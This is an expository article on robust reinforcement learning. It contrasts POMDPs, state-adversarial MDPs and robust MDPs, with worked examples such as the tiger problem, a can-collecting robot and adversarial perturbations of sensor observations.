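# Noisy observations and shifts in the true state: what POMDPs, state-adversarial MDPs and robust MDPs protect a reinforcement learning agent against

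## What the agent sees and what state the environment is in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. Engineers do much of this training in simulators because real machines can break and mistakes with them cost money. Simulators copy the real world only in part, so the agent's performance often drops when it is used there. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022) surveys the methods that aim to prevent this drop, and defines robustness as the ability to cope with variations in the environment or uncertainty about it.

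That definition covers two failures with different causes. In the first, a sensor gives the agent a false reading of the environment's state. In the second, the reading is accurate, but the environment has entered a state the agent never saw in training, or its transition probabilities have changed since training. The two failures can look the same to an observer, because in both the agent does something that would have been sensible in other circumstances.

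### The Markov decision process

The mathematical models of both failures build on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of an agent in an environment. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines it in discrete time steps. At each step the environment is in a state $s$ from a set $S$, and the agent chooses an action $a$ from a set $A$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The transition kernel gives the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The chapter treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. A car's position alone would not meet this requirement, because where the car will be a second later also depends on its speed.

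A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Comparing policies requires a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual one is the discounted sum: a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, so that distant rewards count for less. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the discounted sum that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

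$$V_\pi(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_\pi(s')\bigr],$$

which builds the value of a state from the reward of the next step and the discounted value of wherever that step leads.

One of the chapter's examples, a robot that collects empty cans, is small enough to solve by hand. The state is the robot's battery charge, high or low. Searching on a high battery collects, say, 2 cans and leaves the battery high with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2. Recharging on a low battery collects no cans and returns the battery to high. If the policy searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low, and $\gamma=0.9$, then $V(\text{high})=2+0.9\,[0.8\,V(\text{high})+0.2\,V(\text{low})]$ and $V(\text{low})=0.9\,V(\text{high})$. Solving these gives $V(\text{high})\approx 16.9$ and $V(\text{low})\approx 15.3$.

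If the battery gauge sticks at "high", the robot keeps searching even when its battery is low. Suppose a search on a low battery succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise drains the battery, with a reward of −3, after which someone rescues and recharges the robot. The value of the high state then falls to 14.4. The transition probabilities are unchanged, and the whole loss comes from the robot choosing the wrong action.

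Suppose instead that the gauge works but the battery has aged, so that a search leaves it high with probability 0.4 rather than 0.8. The robot reads its state correctly at every step and takes the action its policy prescribes, but the value still falls to 13.0.

### One pass through the loop

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, places a "disruptor" at each point where the exchange between agent and environment can go wrong. One pass through that exchange runs as follows.

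1. The environment is in the true state $s_t$.
2. The sensors deliver an observation $\tilde s_t$. Noise, delay or an attacker can make it differ from $s_t$.
3. The agent draws an action from its policy, $a_t\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s_t)$, with only the observation to go on.
4. The machinery carries out an action $\tilde a_t$, which may differ from $a_t$ if a part is worn or miscalibrated.
5. The environment draws its next state $s_{t+1}$ from $p(\cdot|s_t,\tilde a_t)$. The kernel $p$ may no longer be that of the nominal environment, the one in which the agent trained.
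6. The agent receives a reward, which noise can also corrupt on the way.

Disturbances can thus enter at the observation, the action, the transition and the reward. In step 5, the next state depends on $s_t$ and not directly on $\tilde s_t$, so a false observation affects the environment only through the agent's action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) build their model on this point in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An adversary replaces the state $s$ with a false state $\nu(s)$ in the agent's input, and the environment continues from $s$.

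An observation perturbation makes the observation differ from the true state without changing the true state. It occurs at step 2. A real state shift changes, relative to training, which states the environment enters or how often it enters them from a given state and action. It occurs at step 5 or before the loop begins. *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks, uses the same scheme as *Robust Gymnasium*. Its environment operator can change either the transition dynamics or the distribution of starting states, while its observation, action and reward operators only corrupt signals.

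An observation perturbation usually also changes which states the environment goes through. The robot with the stuck gauge runs its battery flat, which the robot with a working gauge never does. We can tell the two kinds of disturbance apart by holding the true state and the executed action fixed and comparing the probabilities of the next state with those in training. If they match, the disturbance affected what the agent observed or how its motors carried out the action it chose.

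Action disturbances are hard to classify. Under the comparison just described, they leave the kernel intact, because $p$ still applies to the action that the motors execute. But the agent knows only the action it chose. If a disturbance turns $a$ into $\tilde a$ with probability $D(\tilde a|s,a)$, the probability of reaching $s'$ after choosing $a$ in $s$ is $\sum_{\tilde a}D(\tilde a|s,a)\,p(s'|s,\tilde a)$. To the agent this is a different kernel, so a slipping motor can have the same effect as a slippery floor.

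Corrupted rewards matter mainly while the agent is learning from them, because they cannot change what a frozen policy does. They can still distort the evaluation. Gu and colleagues score a policy by the uncorrupted rewards, whereas the objective in *OmniPiano* sums the corrupted ones.

In *RobustRLlib*, a library of 17 robust learning methods, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep these four places and add two more sources of trouble, delays and changes to the content of a scene. Their account of scenes suggests that disturbances should not be sorted by their everyday names. Poor lighting or a blurred camera mainly affects the observation, while moving an object or a goal may also change the transitions and the rewards. "It got dark" could describe either kind of disturbance, depending on what else changes when the light does.

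### Two cars

Zhang and colleagues illustrate observation perturbation with a car that finds its position by GPS and plans a route to its goal. If the car is one metre from a wall but the GPS places it three metres away, the policy steers for the wrong distance and the car hits the wall. The wall has not moved, and the steering responds as it did in training. The same policy might have passed safely if it had received the true position.

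The other car is an example from *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023). In training it meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Traffic is light at night because people have gone home, which the car cannot sense, but a policy can learn to treat darkness as a sign of a clear road. Then a special event fills the streets one night. The camera shows both the darkness and the traffic correctly, but the car never met heavy traffic at night in training.

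Ding and colleagues built a version of this case in Carla, a driving simulator, and tested an agent trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with no special protection. After the link between daylight and traffic changed, the agent's reward fell to 0.56 of what it had been in the nominal environment. A more accurate sensor would help the car with the bad GPS, but it wouldn't help this one.

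### The average case and the worst case

For any disturbance, the designer must also choose whether to prepare for the average case or the worst case. Suppose the GPS is right with probability 0.9 and two metres off with probability 0.1. A narrow route earns 10 when the reading is right and −20 when it is wrong, because the car crashes. A wide detour earns 5 either way. The narrow route is better on average, at $0.9\cdot 10-0.1\cdot 20=7$ against 5, but the detour is better in the worst case, at 5 against −20.

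Let $J(\pi,\zeta)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under disturbance $\zeta$. The average-case designer maximises the expectation of $J$ over an assumed distribution of $\zeta$, while the worst-case designer maximises the smallest $J$ over a set of allowed disturbances. Moos and colleagues object that the worst-case approach ignores any knowledge of how likely each disturbance is, and so leads to overly cautious solutions. The average-case approach depends on a distribution that may be wrong. Moos and colleagues describe a compromise, distributionally robust optimisation, in which the designer fixes a set of distributions and maximises the expected $J$ under the worst of them.

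Such a set needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A common one is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

$$\|D_1-D_2\|=\tfrac12\sum_{s}|D_1(s)-D_2(s)|.$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling* (Valiant and Wootters, 2025) gives the example of a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The distance between them is $\tfrac12(|0.5-0.6|+|0.5-0.4|)=0.1$. This is also the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any one event, here heads.

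For the GPS, a set with radius 0.2 around the original distribution allows error probabilities up to 0.3. At 0.3 the narrow route earns only $0.7\cdot 10-0.3\cdot 20=1$, so the detour is better. The two routes tie at an error probability of one in six, and the narrow route would be better if the radius were small enough to keep the error probability below that. The choice of route therefore depends on the radius, which the designer has to choose from knowledge of the actual GPS.

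A policy can also be unaffected by faults without doing well in the worst case. If the can-collecting robot only waited for people to bring it cans, and received one per step, its value would be 10 regardless of the gauge reading or the battery's age. The searching policy earned more than that with either fault.

The models in the literature differ in both respects. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), observations follow a known distribution and the goal is a high average return. In a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), the goal is a high return under the worst observations in a set. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state, and the goal is a high return under the worst transition kernel in a set. Does protection against disturbed observations also protect against disturbed transitions, or vice versa?

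Training against bad observations might also prepare an agent for unfamiliar conditions, because an agent that treats its observations as states cannot easily tell a distorted observation from a changed environment. Moos and colleagues remark that distorted perception appears to the agent as changing dynamics. But an agent that trains on false observations still trains in an environment whose transitions do not change. Ding and colleagues conclude that POMDPs and SA-MDPs protect an agent against noise in what it observes but leave it exposed to a shift in the real state. Chen and colleagues likewise caution that robustness to one shift need not extend to others. In their own tests, though, methods did not reliably perform best under the shift they were meant for.

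## Observation noise with a known distribution: partially observable MDPs

A GPS receiver that is wrong one time in ten is much less of a problem when the designer knows the error rate. The agent still cannot tell whether a given reading is false, but it can calculate how likely that is and compare successive readings. The POMDP, which describes this situation, was developed by operations researchers. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) set it out for artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. In their opening example, a robot in an office building sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner.

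### From observations to beliefs

A POMDP adds to an MDP a set $\Omega$ of possible observations and an observation function $O(o|s)$, which gives the probability that the agent receives observation $o$ when the true state is $s$. After each action $a$, the environment draws its next state $s'$ from $p(s'|s,a)$, as in any MDP, and the agent receives an observation drawn from $O(\cdot|s')$. Kaelbling and colleagues let $O$ depend on the last action as well, because some actions, such as reading a sign on the wall, yield information that others do not. The agent knows the transition kernel, the rewards and $O$, but not the state.

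In place of the state the agent keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability $b(s)$ to each true state. Suppose it takes action $a$. Before any observation arrives, it can already predict where the environment is likely to be:

$$\bar b(s')=\sum_{s}p(s'|s,a)\,b(s).$$

When observation $o$ arrives, Bayes' rule weights each candidate state by how probable it makes that observation:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o|s')\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{x}O(o|x)\,\bar b(x)}.$$

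The denominator is $\Pr(o|b,a)$, the probability of receiving $o$ at all. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with the goal on square 3. The agent recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other squares look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and an agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. At first the agent considers squares 1, 2 and 4 equally likely. It moves east and does not see the goal, so it gives square 1 a probability of 0.10 and squares 2 and 4 a probability of 0.45 each. After another move east without seeing the goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.74, because an agent on square 2 would probably have reached the goal with that move.

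The belief holds everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state. No further detail about past actions and observations would help, provided that the agent has computed the belief correctly. A single observation lacks this property, which is the Markov property that an MDP requires of its states. We can therefore build a new MDP whose states are the beliefs. Its value function satisfies

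$$V^*(b)=\max_a\Bigl[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{o}\Pr(o|b,a)\,V^*(b_{a,o})\Bigr],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $b_{a,o}$ is the belief that results from $b$ after action $a$ and observation $o$. The best policy for this belief MDP is also the best policy for the POMDP.

If the agent has the correct $p$ and $O$, its beliefs match the true probabilities of the states, so the first term is the actual expected reward. Kaelbling and colleagues give this argument in answer to the objection that the term seems to reward the agent for merely believing that it is in a good state. The argument fails if $p$ or $O$ is incorrect.

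### A sensor that is right 85% of the time

Kaelbling and colleagues use the tiger problem, which has since become a standard test, to show what good policies look like. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It receives 10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After it opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

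The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 for each side. If it listens and hears the tiger on the left, its belief in "left" rises to

$$\frac{0.85\cdot 0.5}{0.85\cdot 0.5+0.15\cdot 0.5}=0.85.$$

A second reading that agrees raises the belief to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)\approx 0.97$, while one that disagrees cancels the first and returns the belief to 0.5. The belief therefore depends only on how many more readings favor one side than the other, not on their order.

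If the agent believes with probability $b$ that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door earns $10b-100(1-b)$ on average. This exceeds the $-1$ for listening only when $b$ is above 0.9. At 0.85 the agent would lose 6.5 on average, and at 0.97 it would gain 6.7. The second reading is therefore worth taking, even though it gives a reward of $-1$ and has a 0.255 probability of contradicting the first, in which case the agent has to start again.

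The following figures compare policies that open a door as soon as one side leads by a set number of readings. They are computed from these rewards without discounting.

| Lead required | Belief when opening | Average number of readings | Net reward per door | Net reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −45.0 | −45.0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
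| 3 | 0.995 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.98 |

An agent that will open only one door should listen until one side has three more readings than the other. In the repeated problem, stopping at a lead of two earns more reward per step, because each extra reading also delays the next reward. Kaelbling and colleagues, who discount future rewards and solve the problem numerically, also find that the agent should listen until one side leads by two.

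Their solution treats listening as an action like any other, with no separate rule for when to gather information. The agent listens when the improvement in later decisions outweighs the penalty for listening. With exactly two steps left, for example, the best policy is always to listen, however sure the agent is. If the agent opened a door straight away, the tiger would move to a random door and the agent would have nothing useful to do with its last step, so it does better to listen now and decide afterwards.

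### Why the agent needs memory

In an ordinary MDP, the best policy can depend on the current state alone. In the tiger problem, the agent should listen again after a first reading of "tiger on the left" but open a door after a second such reading in a row. A policy that uses only the latest reading cannot distinguish these two cases. Whenever it opens a door, the belief that the door is safe is at most 0.85, so the average loss is at least 6.5. Its best option is to listen forever and lose 1 per step, whereas the policy with memory gains an average of 1.08 per step.

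In some problems, a policy without memory does better if it randomises its actions. Otherwise, the office robot might repeat the same action in every corridor that looks the same and go round in circles. Kaelbling and colleagues still conclude that truly effective behaviour needs a memory of past actions and observations.

That memory can be small. While it runs, the tiger agent only has to keep count of the lead, not compute probabilities. Such a policy is called a finite-state controller. It has a fixed number of memory nodes, each with an action, and a rule that moves the agent between nodes as observations arrive. A less accurate sensor requires a larger controller. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the best policy waited for a lead of five. They also point out that in some POMDPs no finite controller is optimal, because the agent would have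 to count without limit. According to Suilen's (2026) lecture *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, limited memory is often enough for a good approximation in practice.

### How hard the exact solution is

Even with two states, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so one cannot list the states of the belief MDP and solve for each. Exact algorithms work with plans instead. A plan for $t$ steps specifies the first action and, for each observation that might follow, a plan for the remaining $t-1$ steps. In a two-state problem, the value of each plan plotted against the belief is a straight line, and the optimal value at any belief is the height of the highest line there.

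Planning further ahead is difficult because the number of plans grows so quickly. The tiger problem has three one-step plans, $3\cdot 3^2=27$ two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Most are never the best choice at any belief, so algorithms save work by discarding them early, and only five of the 27 two-step plans remain. Kaelbling and colleagues introduced the witness algorithm, which builds the useful plans without generating all the others, but they found it impractical for problems with more than about 15 states and 15 observations.

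Better programming will probably not remove this difficulty. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that MDPs with visible states can be solved in time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size, whereas the version with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The paper also shows that an agent most likely could not carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited computation in advance.

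Even near-optimal policies are hard to find in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* proves for several variants that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best one, unless some widely held assumptions of complexity theory are false. Suilen notes that most objectives are undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, so no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every POMDP.

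These results concern the hardest problems in the class, and designers often face easier ones. Approximate solvers concentrate on beliefs that the agent is likely to reach. Kaelbling and colleagues obtained a very good solution to an 89-state navigation problem with such a method. Evaluating a policy is also much easier than finding the best one. A POMDP and a fixed finite-state controller together form an ordinary Markov chain, whose value an algorithm can compute directly.

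### How deep reinforcement learning approximates the belief

In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policy, the agent usually cannot use the formulas above because it is given neither $p$ nor $O$ and learns only from experience. It therefore needs a substitute for the belief.

The simplest substitute is frame stacking, which gives the network the last $k$ observations together. In the tiger problem, a stack of two readings would let the agent tell whether they agree. Frame stacking fails when the agent needs an observation older than the last $k$. In a T-maze, a standard memory test, a signal at the entrance indicates which way to turn at the end of a corridor, so the stack must be as long as the corridor. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) proposes adaptive stacking, in which the agent learns which observations to keep. On several T-maze tasks, this method performed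 as well as agents whose memory held the right observations by design, and it needed far less memory than an ordinary stack.

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from step to step and updates it with each observation, much as the Bayes update carries the belief forward. These numbers need not be probabilities, because training only rewards the network for keeping information that helps it choose actions.

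Either substitute gives the agent access to the information, but the agent still has to learn to use it. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) tests this with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm. One group of agents saw only the latest observation, and another saw the last 32, which was enough to estimate the hidden variable. After ten million training steps, the median results of the two groups over five runs were indistinguishable. A training parameter, $\lambda$, did make a difference. It sets how much the agent learns from rewards it has actually received and how much from its own estimates of later rewards. The result shows that an agent with enough memory to estimate the hidden variable may perform no better than one with no memory. However, it comes from one small control problem, and the benefit of stacking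 varied with the software implementation, so it does not show that stacking is useless.

A third approach relies on the true state being available in a simulator. Many algorithms train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of the situation. The actor learns from the critic's estimates which actions turned out better than expected. Only the actor is needed after training, so an asymmetric actor-critic method gives the critic the true state during training, while the actor receives observations, as it will in use.

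The critic should not see the true state alone, however. Suppose the tiger is behind the left door. An agent that has heard it twice on the left will open the right door and earn 10, while an agent that has heard it twice on the right will open the left door and lose 100. The true state is the same in both cases, so a critic that sees only the state must give both the same value. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) gives the critic both the true state and the actor's memory. It proves that this critic guides the actor without bias, as a critic with the full history would. In a simulated chase between two quadrotor drones, training with this critic reached the same final return as training with a critic that had its own recurrent network for the history, and it converged faster.

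The critic may not need the full state either. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) compared two kinds of critic that received the whole state with critics that received selected extra signals, on twelve benchmark tasks with 20 training runs each. The critics with selected signals matched or outperformed the full-state critics overall, and did better than both kinds on memory tasks in a four-room maze. A designer who can measure only some hidden quantities during training can still use them, if they are the relevant ones.

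### What happens when the noise model is wrong

The best policy for a POMDP earns the highest average reward under the stated noise, but it does not avoid every bad outcome. The tiger agent still opens the wrong door about 3% of the time, losing 100 each time, because more caution would lower its average reward. An adversary that could choose the readings, as in a state-adversarial MDP, would make this agent open the wrong door every time.

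The average is also only as accurate as the observation function used to compute it. Suppose the agent assumes its hearing is 85% accurate when it is actually 60% accurate. Two agreeing readings then justify a belief of only $0.6^2/(0.6^2+0.4^2)\approx 0.69$, but the agent still computes 0.97 and opens the door. It calculates an expected gain of 6.7 but loses 23.8 on average. Including the penalty for listening, it loses 5.7 per step, far more than the 1 per step it would lose by listening forever. If it used the true accuracy, it would wait until the readings for one side outnumbered those for the other by nine, and would lose about 0.8 per step.

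Much smaller errors can matter too. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) take a finished policy and ask how far the observation probabilities can drift before its value falls below a chosen limit. They compute the policy's value under the worst observation function that changes each probability by at most $\delta$. This worst-case value never increases as $\delta$ grows, so they can find the largest acceptable $\delta$ by bisection.

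For a near-optimal tiger policy, a drift of 0.0149 was enough to reduce the value by 25%, and a drift of 0.0469 reduced it by 85%. The larger drift corresponds to a sensor that is right about 80% of the time instead of 85%. The tiger problem is so sensitive because one wrong door cancels the gains from ten correct ones. Other problems were far less sensitive. In RockSample, where a rover on a grid looks for valuable rocks, the observation probabilities could drift by 0.71 before the policy lost 25% of its value, and even the worst possible observation function reduced the value by only 35%.

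Designers can sometimes choose a policy with this in mind. Kraske and colleagues compare two ways of inspecting manufactured parts. One uses a machine that is 99% accurate, and the other uses a machine that is about 90% accurate with a policy that allows for its errors. Both let through roughly 1 in 100 faulty parts when the machines perform as specified, but the policy for the less accurate machine tolerated considerably more measurement error.

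The model can also be wrong because errors persist from one reading to the next. Under $O(o|s)$, each reading is independent of earlier ones given the state, which isn't true of a gauge that sticks. If a fault in the tiger agent's hearing made the second reading a copy of the first, two agreeing readings would justify a belief of 0.85, not 0.97, even though each reading was right 85% of the time. The designer can repair the model by adding the sensor's condition to the state, but only after realising that the sensor can stick.

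Planning methods for POMDPs generally assume that the transition and observation probabilities are known exactly, as Bovy, Suilen and colleagues stress in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024). Robust POMDPs relax this assumption by allowing a set of possible probabilities. The transition probabilities matter even when noise is the only concern, because the belief update uses $p$ to predict the next state and then $O$ to correct the prediction. If a hidden variable changes the transitions after training, the agent's beliefs can be wrong even if its sensors err exactly as often as the model assumes.

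## Worst-case observation errors: state-adversarial MDPs

A POMDP requires the designer to know how often each sensor error occurs. Sometimes the designer knows only how large an error can be, for example that a GPS reading is never more than two metres off. If someone is tampering with the signal, the errors may have no stable frequency. Zhang and colleagues designed the SA-MDP for these cases. It replaces the error probabilities with a limit on the error, and an adversary chooses the most harmful observation within that limit.

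### The adversary and the perturbation set

An SA-MDP consists of an ordinary MDP and, for each state $s$, a perturbation set $B(s)$ of states that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is $s$. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks one state $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, while the environment continues from $s$. Zhang and colleagues assume that $\nu$ depends only on the current state, does not change over time and is not random. Many attacks on trained neural networks have this form, because the network no longer changes and the same input always leads to the same perturbation.

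$B(s)$ usually contains states near $s$. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a false state belongs to $B(s)$ if each of its coordinates is within a fixed amount $\epsilon$ of the corresponding coordinate of $s$.

The value that the can-collecting robot from the first section can achieve depends heavily on the choice of these sets. Suppose the adversary may show either reading when the battery is low but must show the truth when it is high. The adversary does best by imitating the stuck gauge, which gives the high state a value of 14.4. If it may also show "low" when the battery is high, it can keep the robot at its charger forever, and the value falls to 0.

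A larger $B(s)$ leaves the agent with less information. In the tiger problem, an adversary that may choose either reading can report "left" every time, and the agent's best policy is then to never open a door. If a designer makes $B(s)$ too large, the agent gives up reward to guard against errors that the sensor never makes.

### Why a fixed observation function cannot describe the adversary

If the designer knew $\nu$ in advance, the problem would be a POMDP in which $O(o|s)$ is 1 for $o=\nu(s)$ and 0 for every other observation. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, prove the corresponding result for teams in which each agent has its own adversary.

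But the adversary in an SA-MDP adapts to the agent's policy. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, describe this as a leader-follower game. The agent commits to a policy, and the attacker then studies it and picks the perturbations that reduce the agent's reward most. Changing the policy therefore changes the perturbations, and with them the observation function.

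Han and colleagues use a game with two agents and two states to illustrate the difficulty. In state 1 the agents receive a reward of 1 if they choose the same action, and in state 2 they receive it if they choose different actions. The adversaries may show the agents either state. Agents that see the true state and choose accordingly earn a total discounted reward of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the adversaries always show the wrong state, agents following the same policy earn nothing.

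A designer who knew about the swap could model it in a POMDP and solve the POMDP. The solution reverses the rule and earns 100 for as long as the swap continues. But if the adversaries switch to showing the true state, the reversed rule earns nothing. The POMDP with the swap and the one without it each have a perfect solution that fails completely in the other, so solving either one doesn't protect against adversaries that can choose between them.

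### Evaluating a policy against its worst adversary

When both $\pi$ and $\nu$ are fixed, they act together as a single policy $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, and the ordinary Bellman equation gives its value. To find the value under the worst adversary, Zhang and colleagues add a minimum over the perturbation set:

$$\tilde V_\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V_\pi(s')\bigr].$$

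The false state $\hat s$ appears only in the policy, so all the adversary can do is make the agent act in $s$ as it would normally act in some other state of $B(s)$.

Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy means solving an MDP in which the adversary is the decision-maker. In state $s$ the adversary chooses $\hat s$, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. It reaches $s'$ with probability $\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)$. By standard results about MDPs, if there are finitely many states, there is a worst adversary that needs neither randomness nor memory and is the worst from every starting state.

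To compute $\tilde V_\pi$, one can start from any guess and apply the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, 459 rounds reduce the error to 1% or less of its initial size. This method requires a list of all the states, which is impractical for a task such as a video game. Sun and Zheng point out that an attacker can instead use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a nearly optimal attack, because the attacker's problem is an MDP.

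The policy's value under the worst adversary is also a lower bound on its expected return under any other observation errors that stay within $B(s)$, regardless of how often they occur or whether they depend on one another. The bound holds even for a gauge that sticks, as long as the false reading is in $B(s)$.

### A three-state example

Evaluating a given policy is therefore fairly easy. Finding the best policy is much harder, and Zhang and colleagues show why with an environment of three states and two actions. Action 1 keeps the agent in its current state, and action 2 moves it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 to 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary may show the agent any of the three states at any time, and the discount factor is 0.99.

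(The transition table in their appendix contains slips. For example, it lists action 1 in state 2 as leading to state 3, although the reward for that action is for staying in state 2. The version described here fits the values that they report.)

| Policy | Value without attack (states 1, 2, 3) | Value under attack (states 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
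| Toss a coin in every state | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

Without an adversary, the best policy is to move in state 1 and stay in the other two. It earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-0.99)=100$. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and the agent stays. When the true state is 2 or 3, the adversary shows state 1, and the agent moves.

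The other three policies in the table ignore the observation, so the adversary cannot affect them. An agent that tosses a coin makes the right choice half the time and earns 50 from any state. An agent that always stays earns the maximum from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1. An agent that always moves earns a reward only every third step, when it leaves state 1. Its value is $1/(1-0.99^3)\approx 33.7$ from state 1 and slightly lower from the other states, because the first reward arrives later.

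This environment has eight deterministic policies: "always stay", "always move", and six that stay in some states and move in others. The adversary can reduce the value of all six mixed policies to zero by showing the agent whichever state makes it take the wrong action. The coin-tossing policy is better than "always move" in every state and better than "always stay" in state 1. So an SA-MDP, unlike an ordinary MDP, can have a random policy for which no deterministic policy is at least as good in every state.

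### No policy need be best in every state

Random policies do not completely solve the problem either. In an ordinary MDP, a single policy has the highest value in every state, so the designer can choose it without knowing where the agent will start. Zhang and colleagues prove that an SA-MDP may have no such policy, at least among policies without memory.

The argument uses the same example. A policy that is best in every state must earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as "always stay" does, so it must stay every time it observes state 2 or state 3. It must also earn more than 0 from state 1, because the coin-tossing policy does, so it must sometimes move when it observes state 1. But then the adversary can show state 1 when the true state is 2, and the agent will sometimes move and miss a reward, which lowers its value from state 2 below 100. The designer therefore has to give up some value in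 one state to gain value in another.

### A bound for policies that act alike in similar states

Even without a best policy, a designer may want to know how much an adversary can take from a given one. Since the adversary can only make the agent act as it would in another state of $B(s)$, a policy that acts almost the same throughout $B(s)$ should lose little. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind:

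$$\max_s\bigl[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\bigr]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(\cdot|s)-\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\|,$$

$$\alpha=2\Bigl[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigr]\max|R|.$$

The left side is the largest loss in value that the worst adversary can cause. The right side contains the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities in a true state and in one of its permitted false versions. The 1 in the brackets accounts for the immediate reward of a changed action, and the fraction accounts for its effect on which states the agent visits later.

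That fraction becomes very large when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is

$$\alpha=2\Bigl[1+\frac{0.99}{0.01^2}\Bigr]=2\cdot 9901=19{,}802.$$

No policy in such a task can be worth more than 100 or less than 0, so no adversary can cause a loss of more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance is below $100/19{,}802\approx 0.005$, which means that a false observation shifts less than about half a percentage point of probability from one set of actions to another. At $\gamma=0.9$ the constant is 182 and the largest possible loss is 10, so the distance has to be below about 0.055.

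Part of this weakness comes from the method of proof. Suppose that the distance never exceeds $\delta$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1. One can then match each run under attack with a run without attack so that, until they separate, both choose the same action with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each step. The two runs earn the same reward until they separate, so the loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\delta}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

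At $\gamma=0.99$ this limit is 33 for $\delta=0.005$ and 50 for $\delta=0.01$. It stays below 100 for every $\delta$ below 1, so unlike the original bound, it never becomes vacuous.

Some tasks reach this sharper limit exactly. One example is a robot on a narrow path that earns 1 for each safe step and nothing after a fall. If an adversary can raise the chance of a wrong step from 0 to 1%, the robot's value drops from 100 to about 50. A small difference in behaviour can therefore greatly reduce the value if the task does not let the agent recover from mistakes.

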